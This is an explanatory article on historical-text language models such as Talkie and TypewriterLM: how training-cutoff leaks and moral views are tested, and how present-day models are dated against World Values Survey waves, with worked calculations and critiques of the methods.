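Nearly all the example conversations available for post-training are modern. Training a period model on them would teach it modern facts and a modern idea of how an assistant should behave.

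Levine and colleagues began with old books that already have something like a question-and-answer structure. They turned etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and collections of fables into instruction-answer pairs, and trained Talkie on those pairs.

This was not enough for reliable conversation, so the next two stages used present-day models. Talkie answered newly written prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. The developers then used direct preference optimisation to train Talkie to give the kinds of answer the judge preferred. Its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In the last stage, the developers trained Talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

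Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this training "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After the training, a smaller version with 7 billion parameters answered in the list format of a modern web article.

The judge was rating how well Talkie followed instructions, but even a slight moral preference could have had a large effect on Talkie's answers. Suppose Talkie initially approves of a working wife in 20% of its answers and disapproves in the rest, and the judge prefers an approving answer to a disapproving one 60% of the time. Direct preference optimisation has a setting, β, which controls how closely the model sticks to its earlier behaviour. If training reached its mathematical optimum, it would multiply the odds of approval by 1.5 to the power of 1/β. Approval would rise from 20% to 27% with β at 1, and to 94% with β at 0.1, a common choice. Real training usually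 stops short of the optimum, and the judge may have had no such preference. But a researcher can't assume that the chat version kept the base model's morals just because nobody tried to change them.

When Underwood and colleagues asked Talkie for text from a particular year, the base model's answers seemed on average 30 years too modern, compared with 13 years for the chat version. Conversational training evidently did not make Talkie's prose sound more modern overall. The chat version may simply be better at following a request for a particular date, and the comparison did not measure moral judgments.

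Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM's training answers altogether. Each answer draws on a passage from before 1913 and may use only words from that passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Any numbers must also come from the passage. Small changes are allowed to fix recognition errors or adjust word endings, and a program rejects any answer that breaks these rules.

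They used this method to produce 1,000 examples. Claude Opus wrote the questions to fit the answers, and people checked them for historical consistency and leaked knowledge. The researchers then trained the TypewriterLM base model to write questions itself, which yielded 287,860 more question-answer pairs. A separate version of the 1,000-example set added 30 longer dialogues, half of them from parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864, with the original speeches as the answers.

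TypewriterLM's rule limits vocabulary but not meaning. It would accept both the invented sentence "A wife should obey her husband and should not follow her own will" and its opposite, "A wife should follow her own will and should not obey her husband," because they use the same words. Present-day models also ranked the candidate answers and filtered the pairs, so they could still influence which old opinions the model learned to repeat. The risk is smaller than with Talkie because no modern judge scored TypewriterLM's own answers during training.

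The stricter method may leave a model less able to recall events. Luo and colleagues asked period models about events from before their cutoffs, and counted an answer as successful only if it gave the correct year and some other correct information. Talkie's chat version succeeded on 34.5% of the events and the better TypewriterLM version on 6.2%. Talkie is also larger and has far more training text, so the training answers can't explain the whole difference.

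Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their own period base models as judges. This would remove Claude's preferences from that stage, if a model trained on old text can judge conversations well enough.

### Measuring surprise at later events

To test a cutoff, researchers can measure how unexpected a model finds descriptions of later events. Luo and colleagues gave each model a one-line description of an event and its year, and calculated the bits per byte:

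bits per byte = total prediction penalty ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes in the description)

The prediction penalty is the same negative logarithm that pretraining minimizes, added up over the description. Dividing it by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits. Dividing again by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, makes scores comparable across models that split words differently. If a 60-byte description has a total penalty of 62.4, its score is 62.4 ÷ (0.693 × 60), or 1.5 bits per byte. A higher score means the model gave the text a lower probability.

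Across 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines covering 1700 to 2025, Talkie's base model averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for those after it. TypewriterLM's average rose from 1.24 to 1.60. A present-day Llama model stayed fairly level over the same period. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for Talkie using nearly 5,000 event descriptions from *The New York Times*. The rise was strongest for the 1950s and 1960s and levelled off after that.

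Such a rise is good evidence that the corpus contains much less about later events than earlier ones, but part of it may come from unfamiliar words. *Wieszcz-XIX* reduced this problem by placing period and post-1918 vocabulary in matching sentences. The largest Polish model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words, a gap that two modern Polish models did not show. This confirms that the model lacks later vocabulary, but vocabulary is only part of what a cutoff should exclude.

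A rise in surprise also doesn't reveal the exact cutoff date. Liu tested this on Chinese court histories that describe events year by year, using small models with the same design but different corpora. For the model with an 1840 cutoff, surprise relative to a modern model was 1.33 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. Adding later court records and books, just 2.7% more text, lowered this ratio to 1.16. The two models began to differ in the 1820s, where the added records start, rather than in 1840, so the test was detecting which years the sources covered.

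Small leaks are even harder to detect. Liu's final corpus contained at least four books that seemed to date from after 1840, along with later prefaces and notes, and none of the tests on the model exposed them. Talkie's measured surprise rises clearly after 1930, even though information about the United Nations leaked into the model.

Direct questions can reveal leaks that an average hides, but only if the model can recall what it has learned. Luo and colleagues asked Talkie's chat version about 1,025 events after its cutoff. It recalled 0.0% of them under the strict standard and 0.9% under a looser one that did not require the year. Yet in an earlier run it had correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933. Another period model, TimeCapsuleLLM, leaked nothing, but it also answered no questions correctly about events before its cutoff.

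### Why a factual cutoff does not establish a moral one

Facts are easier to check than values because many facts have a first possible date. No one in 1913 could have known about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but some people already believed in racial equality, and John Stuart Mill had argued for the equality of the sexes in 1869. If TypewriterLM defends a married woman's right to work, it may have learned this from Mill's contemporaries, from a misdated volume of the 1960s or from training answers selected by a present-day model. The answer alone doesn't show which source it came from. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into the model without their tests detecting it.

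The software around a model can alter its apparent morals as well. Yakura and colleagues argue that a cutoff has to apply to the whole system people use, including its prompts, any documents it retrieves and its safety components. Their participants used Talkie through a moderated interface. If a modern safety filter removed the most offensive answers in a study like this, participants would see a milder version of 1930's morals than the model had learned.

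Yakura and colleagues recommend checking a period model's moral positions against evidence from the time. For Talkie, the earliest polls they used date from 1936, six years after its training text ends. For a model whose training text ends in 1913, there are no national opinion polls from the time to check against.

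## Testing what moral views a period model reproduces

Nobody polled the public in 1890, and some psychologists hope that period models can supply the missing data. Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, proposed training models on historical texts and treating their answers as those of "simulated historical participants". Researchers could then give a modern questionnaire to simulated Victorians, or even simulated ancient Romans.

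In an interview for Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, Michael Varnum pointed to a study in which ChatGPT answered as the participants in 70 large survey experiments. Its results correlated at about 0.9 with those from real people. ChatGPT learned from text by a very wide range of recent writers, and the researchers could compare its answers with real results. A model of 1890 learns from a narrower range of writers, and researchers have no such survey results from 1890 to check it against.

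### The gap between a period's texts and its people

Varnum accepts that a model trained on historical texts will lean towards the views of the educated elite, who wrote most of what survives. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* goes further and argues that these models reflect surviving archives rather than past minds or populations. It distinguishes claims about texts, discourse and whole populations. If a period model's answers express disapproval of working wives, they are fair evidence that its training text mostly did too, and they may show how published writers argued about the subject. They are only weak evidence of what most people thought.

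Talkie shows how narrow a period model's range of voices can be. In Res Obscura, Breen asked 70 copies of the model for their profession, age and place of residence. The personas were overwhelmingly male and surprisingly often lived in London, with professions such as "Physician", "Journalist" and "Gentleman". When Breen asked 100 copies what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. One copy named Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his likely successor. Talkie's answers about a working wife may therefore be closer to the views of a London gentleman of 1860 than to American opinion in 1930. Breen thinks the conversational training contributed to this, because it used etiquette manuals, including one from 1859.

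Varnum suggests weighting the answers to correct for underrepresented groups. Suppose 95% of the text on working wives comes from educated writers, 20% of whom approve, and 5% comes from mill workers, 60% of whom approve. Overall approval in the text is 22%. If mill workers made up half the population, the correct figure would be 40%. But a researcher can calculate this only if they know which group each answer reflects, and a model asked to reply as a mill worker may repeat what gentlemen wrote about mill workers. Varnum also proposes using what psychologists know about social class today, which risks projecting present-day attitudes onto the past. Varnum's suggestion to compare the model's answers with other historical records is safer.

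### Turning old polls into questions

Yakura and colleagues based their moral questions for Talkie on opinion polls. One pool of about 420 wordings included Gallup questions first asked between 1935 and 1969. A second pool of 44 came from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. For this pool, they favoured questions on which opinion had changed the most.

They then removed questions that would not work as a moral test of a pre-1930 model, such as questions of fact (whether smoking causes lung cancer) and questions about behaviour (whether someone went to church last week). They reworded others. One question, from a 1936 poll, mentioned "the birth control movement", which few people would recognise today, so the new version described married couples limiting the number of their children.

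Of the 41 questions that passed, Yakura and colleagues chose twelve, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. They cover:

- married women's paid work and women in high political office;
- contraception, abortion and euthanasia;
- premarital sex, same-sex relations and interracial marriage;
- the death penalty, physical punishment of children and police permits for buying guns;
- the employment of an openly homosexual teacher.

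The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence with no moral words in it, so the judgment had to come from the model. For example, the 1936 poll question on working wives became a sentence about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough to support them both, with blanks for the verdict and the reason.

Small changes in wording could change what the model was judging. Talkie responded to "For a woman to end a pregnancy" as if it meant childbirth, so the researchers added "deliberately". Sentences about public relief that began with the amount spent drew the answer "large", which described the amount rather than giving a moral verdict. When asked for a verdict and a reason together, Talkie tended to repeat the verdict as the reason, so the researchers asked for a one-word verdict first and a short reason in a second request.

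They sampled 25 answers to each question and generally used one that took the side the model chose most often. Talkie called the death penalty for murder "justifiable" and interracial marriage "unsuccessful", the latter on the grounds that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". On euthanasia and physical punishment, some answers were in favor and others against.

In 94 of 300 initial answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers restricted it to a positive or negative judgment. The two models then took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. The researchers had deliberately chosen contested subjects, so this result doesn't show how often the models disagree on moral questions in general.

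It is also unclear which version of Talkie gave the answers. Yakura and colleagues describe it as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as having no instruction tuning in the next. This matters because Claude helped train the instruction-tuned version and may have influenced its moral judgments.

### Checking the answers against the oldest polls

After choosing the answers, Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie's position on the eight Gallup questions with the majority view in the oldest available poll. Talkie matched the majority on five of the eight. Without abortion, where the 1962 poll had asked about a specific case rather than abortion in general, it matched on five of seven.

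Neither score is strong evidence. Coin tosses would match at least five of eight polls 36% of the time, and at least five of seven 23% of the time. A present-day model might have done as well. Talkie and GPT-5.5 took the same side on only two of the twelve questions, so GPT-5.5 must have matched between one and five of the eight polls, depending on which two questions those were.

The polls are also too late. The earliest dates from 1935 or later, and others are from the 1960s, while much of Talkie's training text is from the nineteenth century. For example, only 18% of Americans approved of working wives in 1936, but a majority did by 1969. If only the 1969 poll had survived, a model that correctly reproduced the attitudes of 1936 would have failed the test, while one that had picked up later attitudes from leaked text would have passed.

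Even a poll from the right year would leave some uncertainty if researchers compared only majorities. A model that disapproves in 13 of 25 answers counts the same as one that disapproves in all 25, although public opinion may have been evenly split or nearly unanimous. The 25 answers also aren't a sample of 25 people. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat the agreement as evidence about the model's voice, not as a test of whether the model matches the opinion of its era.

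### How Talkie changed people's view of the past

Yakura and colleagues mainly wanted to see how a period model affects people today. They focused on the illusion of moral decline, the belief that people used to be more moral. Mastroianni and Gilbert had earlier found that this belief is common, even though people's ratings of their contemporaries have stayed fairly stable over decades of surveys.

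The researchers recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people today and people about 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. They then talked briefly with their model and guessed how it would complete four of the twelve sentences. They had up to three attempts at each sentence and received a score after every attempt. After another conversation, they repeated the ratings. The median session took 22 minutes.

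| | Talkie: before and after | GPT-5.5: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49, then 4.66 | 5.54, then 5.39 |
| Rating of people today minus rating of people 100 years ago | −0.80, then 0.07 | −0.61, then −0.54 |
| Share who thought people value morality less today | 61.2%, then 40.5% | 53.8%, then 50.4% |

Among people who used Talkie, the average belief in moral decline disappeared. The gap between their ratings of the past and present changed by 0.79 points more than in the GPT-5.5 group (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Nearly all of the change came from lower ratings of the past. Talkie users also lowered their opinion of how well people a century ago had lived up to their values, though the difference from the GPT-5.5 group was smaller.

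The participants changed their minds about the people of the 1920s after talking to a model that may not represent those people, and about kindness and honesty after discussing very different subjects. Talkie's users often asked about women's rights, race and homosexuality, where they probably expected the past to look worst, but someone can hold prejudiced views on interracial marriage and still value honesty.

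The comparison with GPT-5.5 also leaves other explanations open. Talkie is smaller, writes differently, and was described to participants as a historical model. Some of the effect could come from that description. Participants' scores at guessing Talkie's answers had almost no correlation with their change in belief (0.08). Yakura and colleagues measured the effect only minutes after the conversation, so it may not last.

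They suggest repeating the experiment with Talkie's modern twin. The twin could complete the twelve sentences as it is, but it would need further training before participants could talk to it.

### Prompts that name a group and prompts that do not

A question about interracial marriage gives the model its subject, so it doesn't show what a period model brings up unprompted. *Wieszcz-XIX* tested this by having its largest Polish model continue 2,577 openings from period documents that never mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. The model named such a group in 12.4% of its continuations, and a smaller model did so in 12.8%.

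Naming a group isn't necessarily prejudiced. A person checked 32 of the largest model's 320 flagged continuations against a written definition of prejudice and judged three prejudiced. If that share holds for the rest, around 1% of all the neutral continuations contain prejudice, though a count of three leaves a wide margin of error.

The project also prompted the models with a phrase from the period press, "The Jewish question in Galicia". One model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote what looked like a population report, but it listed 700,000 foreign Jews and only 82,000 Jews in total for the same province. The larger model continued a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", with a birth announcement.

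These examples show that the prompt can bring out a prejudice the model rarely expresses otherwise, but not how much more often it does so, because the project took only one continuation from each model for the phrase about Galicia. A fair comparison would sample both kinds of prompt hundreds of times and apply the same definition of prejudice to both. It would also measure how often ordinary Polish print of the period named these groups, since the test used only documents that never did.

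The choice of judge can change the result more than the choice of prompt. When five present-day language models judged an earlier set of 301 flagged continuations, one labeled 6.3% of them prejudiced and another 39.9%, although all five had nearly the same written definition. A researcher who relies on an AI judge may therefore be measuring present-day ideas of prejudice, as applied by one particular model.

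The collection of Polish texts is also uneven. About four-fifths came from a single digital library, and 94% of the scanned documents were issues of periodicals. A prejudice common in Kraków newspapers could therefore be mistaken for a general Polish attitude.

### Models fine-tuned on a decade or a century

Some researchers start with a present-day model and train it further on text from a particular period. This requires far less text than training a period model from scratch, but the model has already learned about later events and attitudes.

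*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues, 2025) used BookPAGE, a collection of 593 bestselling novels published from 1950 to 2019. The researchers fine-tuned three present-day models separately on each decade's novels, then asked them to complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". GPT-4 sorted the answers by gender. Llama 3 70B made the CEO a woman in 8% of answers after training on the 1950s novels and in 22% after training on the 2010s novels.

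Each decade had only 50 answers, so this was a rise from 4 answers to 11. The starting model also seems to matter at least as much as the decade. Across all seven decades, the Llama versions made the CEO a woman in an average of 10% of answers and the Gemini versions in 26%, even though both were trained on the same books. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the books are the main source of the biases. Their results for nurses fit this conclusion better than their results for CEOs, since all three models made the nurse a woman in about 70% of answers.

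The role of CEO didn't appear in the 1950s novels, so Llama must have learned what a CEO is from its original training. Madhusudan and colleagues count it as an advantage that they can ask the model about roles missing from the books, but the answers then mix two periods.

Their results for mathematicians are even harder to attribute to the books. After training on the 1950s novels, Llama made a mathematician Black in 28% of answers and white in 20%. With the 2010s novels, the share of Black mathematicians fell to 6%. Madhusudan and colleagues link this fall to the underrepresentation of Black scientists in recent literature. But 1950s bestsellers, mostly by white authors, are unlikely to have featured more Black mathematicians than white ones, so the high starting figure probably reflects the original model.

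In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach, training two sizes of Llama 3 on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, for a total of 18 models. They compared the models using 5,104 questions and combined the answers into scores on 19 dimensions, such as loyalty and avoiding deception.

On questions about worldview, models of distant centuries generally differed from each other more than models of neighbouring centuries did. On moral foundations, such as care and fairness, the models of all nine centuries were much alike. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality may have been fairly stable through history, but the models may also be alike because they all began as Llama 3.

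The way Qiu and colleagues first measured similarity could hide real differences too. They used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of scores:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Suppose one model scores 0.6 on authority, 0.5 on loyalty and 0.4 on care, while another scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their rankings of the three values are reversed, yet their cosine similarity is 0.73 ÷ 0.77, or about 0.95, where 1 means the two sets of scores point in the same direction. Qiu and colleagues rescaled the measure for a second set of models.

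Qiu and colleagues may also have removed some of the text's period character when they prepared it. They used a present-day model, Mistral-7B, to clean the documents and instructed it to translate older English and other languages into modern English. One sample is dated 1269, but its wording is that of a much later translation. Some questions would also have made little sense to people of the period, such as one about a university student who misses a graded assignment. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

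Comparing versions of one model fine-tuned on text from different decades has an advantage over comparing Talkie with GPT-5.5. The versions share the same design and original training, so differences between them should come mostly from the added text. This makes them better suited to detecting changes between periods than to establishing what people believed in any one period.

### Designing a better test

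To test whether Talkie gives disapproving answers about working wives because of when its training text was written, a researcher would first ask the question in several ways, including a reversed version and one about a particular family. Asking one version 25 times shows only how much the answers vary at random, and only roughly. If 15 of the 25 answers are disapproving, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. If Talkie gives disapproving answers both about a wife taking a job and about her refusing one, there may be no stable view to trace to a period.

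The modern twin should answer the same questions. If Talkie disapproves 70% of the time and its twin 65%, the era of the text explains little of the result. Using the base version of both models avoids Claude's influence. Comparing a family of models with different cutoffs would also be useful.

The researcher should add neutral prompts, such as the opening of a story about a couple who are short of money. The model's continuation can show whether the wife looks for work and whether the narrator treats this as a misfortune. People should judge the continuations by a written definition, without knowing which model produced each one.

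The 1936 poll, which asked almost the same question, can serve as outside evidence. For models with earlier cutoffs, the researcher needs other records, such as votes. In 1912, for instance, Oregon voters approved women's suffrage and Wisconsin voters rejected it. Only men could vote, but the results include many who never published anything. The researcher should choose such evidence before seeing the model's answers, and check both the model and the twin against it.

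Finally, the researcher needs to estimate leakage for the specific subject being tested, because the overall figure can mislead even when it is as low as in the Polish corpus. Suppose only 0.1% of a corpus is later text, and that text mentions same-sex relations 500 times per million tokens, compared with once per million in the period text. A third of the corpus's mentions of the subject would then come from the later text. If the corpus is public, a researcher can search for these passages, remove them and train a small model on the rest to see whether its answers on the subject change.

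## Dating a present-day model against repeated opinion surveys

National polls began too late to check most period models, but researchers can compare a present-day model with decades of results from surveys such as the World Values Survey, which has completed seven waves since 1981. If a model's estimate of American opinion fits the 2006 survey better than the 2017 one, the estimate may be out of date.

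To date a model, researchers choose questions that appeared with the same wording in several survey waves. They ask the model how people would answer each question, without naming a year, and measure how far its response distribution is from the distribution in each wave. The model's default year is the year of the wave with the smallest distance, and the lag is the number of years from then to the latest survey.

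Requiring the same questions in every wave rules out many of them. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) found 144 suitable questions in wave 7 of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022, after excluding questions with a factual answer and questions about a person's own recent experience. Only 75 of these had also appeared in both waves 5 and 6, and adding wave 4 would have left 48. Even repeated questions can change slightly. Daryani and colleagues note that the answer option "quite happy" in wave 4 became "rather happy" in later waves.

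### Why researchers ask for percentages

A researcher can get a response distribution from a model in at least three ways. They can read the probability the model gives to each answer as its next word, have the model answer the question many times and count the answers, or ask it to state the percentages.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting a distribution of answers from a model, using surveys of political opinions, values and interest in books. Each method was scored by the share of answers it assigned to the wrong option. For GPT-4, the error was 23% with stated percentages, 28% with a string of 30 single answers, and 55% with next-word probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 36%, which is lower than the error from next-word probabilities. Stated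 percentages were also the most accurate for the other four models.

Meister and colleagues ran a simpler test that helps explain the difference. They told a model how often a biased coin lands on heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's next-word probabilities were far from the rate given in the prompt, although it could give the right percentages in writing and write out a realistic series of flips. Next-word probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options, especially after post-training.

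*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), by Gong, Sanders and Schneier, reached a similar result with 84 policy questions from an American election survey. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate and less overconfident when it estimated the distribution of answers than when it posed as individual respondents.

Stated percentages are therefore the best of the three for finding out what a model has learned about a population, but not for finding out the model's own judgments.

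### Measuring the distance

Most survey questions have ordered answers, and the measure of distance should take that order into account. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question that everyone answers with "a great deal". A measure that only counts mismatched answers would penalize a model equally for predicting "a fair amount", which is nearly right, and "not at all", which is as wrong as possible.

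They chose the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by two places takes twice as much work as moving them by one. For N evenly spaced options, it can be calculated from running totals:

W(p, q) = (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |P₍N−1₎ − Q₍N−1₎|) ÷ (N − 1)

P₁ is the share choosing the first option in distribution p, P₂ is the share choosing either of the first two, and so on. The Q values are the same totals for distribution q. Dividing by N − 1 makes W range from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when everyone in one population chooses one end of the scale and everyone in the other chooses the opposite end. The alignment score is the average of 1 − W over all the questions, so 1 is a perfect match.

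Suppose a survey asks whether a married woman should be free to take a job even if her husband can support her. The figures below are invented.

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 survey | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10, 40, 80 |
| 2010 survey | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20, 60, 90 |
| 2020 survey | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% | 40, 80, 95 |
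| Model's estimate | 25% | 45% | 20% | 10% | 25, 70, 90 |

The model's running totals differ from those of the 2000 survey by 15, 30 and 10 points. These add up to 0.55, which divided by 3 gives a distance of 0.18. The distance is 0.05 from the 2010 survey and 0.10 from the 2020 survey. The alignment scores are therefore 0.82, 0.95 and 0.90, so the default year is 2010 and the lag is ten years.

That lag is imprecise because the method can only choose years in which a survey took place. The model's estimate of 70% agreement is halfway between the survey results of 60% in 2010 and 80% in 2020. If opinion changed steadily between those surveys, agreement reached 70% in 2015, and the lag is five years.

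A model that has learned nothing about public opinion can also look old-fashioned. If it gave each option 25%, its distance would be 0.10 from both the 2000 and 2010 surveys, but 0.22 from the 2020 survey. Opinion in this example moved from an even split to a large majority, so a cautious answer near the middle is closer to the older surveys. These equal shares would also have an alignment score of 0.90 against the 2000 survey, so high alignment scores are easy to get.

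### The latest wave fits best on average

Liu and colleagues used the 75 shared questions to compare models with waves 5, 6 and 7. Their default prompt named neither a country nor a year, and asked for a distribution based on how humans might respond. They scored the same answers against each country's results in each wave. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored highest on average in wave 7, the latest.

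This result covers only a few countries, and the way Liu and colleagues chose them probably favoured wave 7. They calculated how well the worldwide average answer matched each country in wave 7, and kept a country only if the model's score was within 0.02 of that figure. Since the models matched most countries less well than the worldwide average did, this left countries that the model matched unusually well in wave 7. Six countries remained for GPT-5, including Argentina, Japan and Taiwan, and seven for DeepSeek-R1, including Germany and the United States. Such a good match is often partly luck, which would not carry over to wave 5. Choosing the countries by their fit to wave 5 instead would show how much the selection affected the result.

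Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. The people who rated models' answers during post-training may have rewarded the views of their own time, and the growth of social media has produced far more recent text than old text. The study tested neither explanation, and either could produce the same pattern. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions could help distinguish them.

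*SocioBench* (2025), by contrast, had Llama 3.3 70B answer as respondents to the International Social Survey Programme, which repeats the same topics about once a decade, and found no systematic drift in the model's accuracy between older and newer rounds. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points on work and rose by 2.0 points on religion. But accuracy at guessing individual answers is an imprecise way to date a model, because it depends heavily on how divided people are.

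A model can also be closest to the latest survey on average even when many of the individual comparisons don't show this. Saha and colleagues matched models' undated estimates to surveys one question and country at a time, and the latest survey was the closest in only 46% to 48% of cases.

### Forty countries on a two-axis map

Daryani and colleagues made the most detailed attempt so far to date models this way. They selected the 40 countries that the World Values Survey covered at least three times between about 1999 and 2023, including in wave 7. Fourteen countries had four surveys and 26 had three, giving 134 combinations of country and wave.

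The researchers asked four models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) to estimate the answers to ten questions in each country. Some prompts named only the country, and others also named the year of a survey. They put every question to each model ten times and averaged the percentages.

They then reduced the answers to a position on the traditional–secular and survival–self-expression axes of what is called the Inglehart–Welzel map. The ten questions yield 13 measures, eight for the first axis and five for the second. For each measure, the calculation is:

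contribution = ± (average answer − overall average) ÷ overall standard deviation

Each question's sign is positive if a higher answer is more secular or more self-expressive. On whether abortion is justifiable, for example, respondents across all the surveys averaged 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2.81. If a model's estimate for a country averages 5, the question contributes (5 − 3.23) ÷ 2.81, or 0.63, towards the secular end. A country's position on each axis is the plain average of its contributions, and the distance between two positions is the straight-line distance.

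This comparison is coarser than the Wasserstein distance because it uses only averages. A country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10 gets the same score as one where half answer 5 and half answer 6.

Much of the map also covers things other than morals in the narrow sense. The self-expression axis includes how happy people are, whether they have signed a petition and whether they trust others. Only the questions on abortion and homosexuality are about whether something is justifiable, and the map omits both questions for Egypt, Peru and Turkey because too few people there answered them in at least one wave. A lag on this map is therefore a lag in national culture broadly, and moral attitudes could lag by more or less.

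The models placed countries fairly accurately. When given only a country's name, they placed it an average of 0.15 (Gemini) to 0.24 (Qwen) from its latest surveyed position. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map. The estimates were best for Iran and worst for Thailand, and four of the five least accurate were for countries in East and Southeast Asia.

To find the default year, the researchers looked for the survey closest to each model's undated estimate in each of 36 countries. They left out four other countries that had barely changed.

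| Model | Average lag in years (95% interval) | Median lag | Countries closest to their latest survey | Average distance from latest survey | Average distance from the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 (2.6 to 6.6) | 0 | 20 of 36 (56%) | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 (2.6 to 7.0) | 0 | 21 of 36 (58%) | 0.230 | 0.270 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 (4.0 to 8.1) | 5.5 | 15 of 36 (42%) | 0.194 | 0.222 |
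| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 (4.9 to 9.3) | 6 | 13 of 36 (36%) | 0.180 | 0.184 |

On average across countries, every model was closest to the latest survey, as Liu and colleagues had found. The lag appears only when each country gets its own default year. For Gemini and Qwen, the typical country has no lag, and a minority of countries with long lags raises the average.

Claude's estimates were on average only 0.004 further from the second-latest survey than from the latest, so a slight change in its answers could move the default year of many countries by a whole wave. Daryani and colleagues cite a check by Liu and colleagues, who changed the order of the options and the examples in their prompts and found correlations above 0.96 with the original results. But that check compared the models' scores across countries, so the correlation would stay high even if a new prompt raised or lowered every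 country's score together. It doesn't show whether the nearest wave would stay the same.

### How much lag an up-to-date model would show

Errors towards the future and the past do not cancel out, because no estimate can match a survey later than the newest one. An error towards the future therefore counts as a lag of zero, while an error towards the past can count as a lag of six years or more.

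Daryani and colleagues do not correct for this. They report that all four confidence intervals exclude zero, but they calculated the intervals by resampling countries, and no country can have a lag below zero. The intervals would therefore also exclude zero for an up-to-date model that made ordinary errors.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each country moves in a straight line on the map and has three surveys, seven years apart. Suppose also that the model has no real lag, so its estimates centre on the latest survey, with random errors that are equally likely in every direction and average 0.18 units, as Claude's do. If neighbouring surveys are 0.10 units apart, the latest survey is the closest to the model's estimate in 64% of countries, and the average apparent lag is 3.6 years. If they are 0.20 units apart, the figures are 76% and 1.8 years.

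Opinion in eight of the 36 countries moved less than 0.15 units in ten years, which is no more than the average error of the most accurate model. For these countries, which survey comes out nearest to the model is close to random.

By this standard, most of the measured lag for Gemini and Qwen could come from the method. The evidence of a real lag is stronger for GPT and Claude. If opinion moved along a straight path, an up-to-date model whose errors were equally likely in either direction would be closest to the latest survey in at least half of all countries, however large its errors. GPT was closest to the latest survey in 42% of countries and Claude in 36% (13 of 36). But a fair coin would give 13 or fewer heads in 36 tosses about 7% of the time, so Claude's share alone doesn't establish that it lags.

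Claude's result may also have arisen because Claude placed countries too close together on the traditional–secular axis, with only 65% of their real spread. Suppose a secular country and a religious one are both becoming more secular. Pulling both towards the middle makes the secular country look as it did years ago, which counts as a lag, and makes the religious country look more secular than it has ever been, which counts as zero. A model that understates the differences between countries will therefore have a positive average lag even if none of its information is old.

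The study can also understate the lag, because it measures from each country's latest survey, conducted between 2017 and 2023, rather than from the present. The latest American survey in the study dates from 2017, so a 2026 model that describes the America of 2017 gets a lag of zero.

A fairer measure would let the default year fall after the latest survey. A researcher could draw a line through each country's past positions, extend it, and find the point on the line closest to the model's estimate. Errors that date the model too late would then offset errors that date it too early, though the result would depend on opinion continuing in the same direction.

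The eighth wave of the World Values Survey will provide a better check. The World Values Survey (2025) began this wave in January 2024 and planned to continue it until 2026. Saha and colleagues note that its results were not yet available when they built their benchmark. Daryani and colleagues have published the four models' answers, so anyone will be able to repeat the analysis with the new wave added. If many estimates that now match wave 7 turn out to be closer to wave 8, the models were more current than they now appear.

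### Ahead on one axis and behind on the other

The direction of the errors is more informative than the lag. Nearly all the countries moved towards secular values and self-expression over the period, so a model that was simply a few years out of date would underestimate both.

None of the four models clearly shows the expected pattern. Qwen placed countries 0.12 units too far towards self-expression, GPT 0.09 and Claude 0.04, while Gemini had no tilt on that axis. On the traditional-secular axis, Claude, GPT and Gemini placed countries about 0.05 too far towards traditional values, and Qwen placed them 0.07 too far towards secular ones. Gemini comes closest to the pattern, but only on one axis.

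Qwen's result shows the weakness of the nearest-survey method. On average, Qwen placed countries beyond their latest surveyed position on both axes, in the direction most of them had been moving. The method still gave it a lag of 4.7 years, because placements ahead of the latest survey counted as zero lag while those behind it counted in full.

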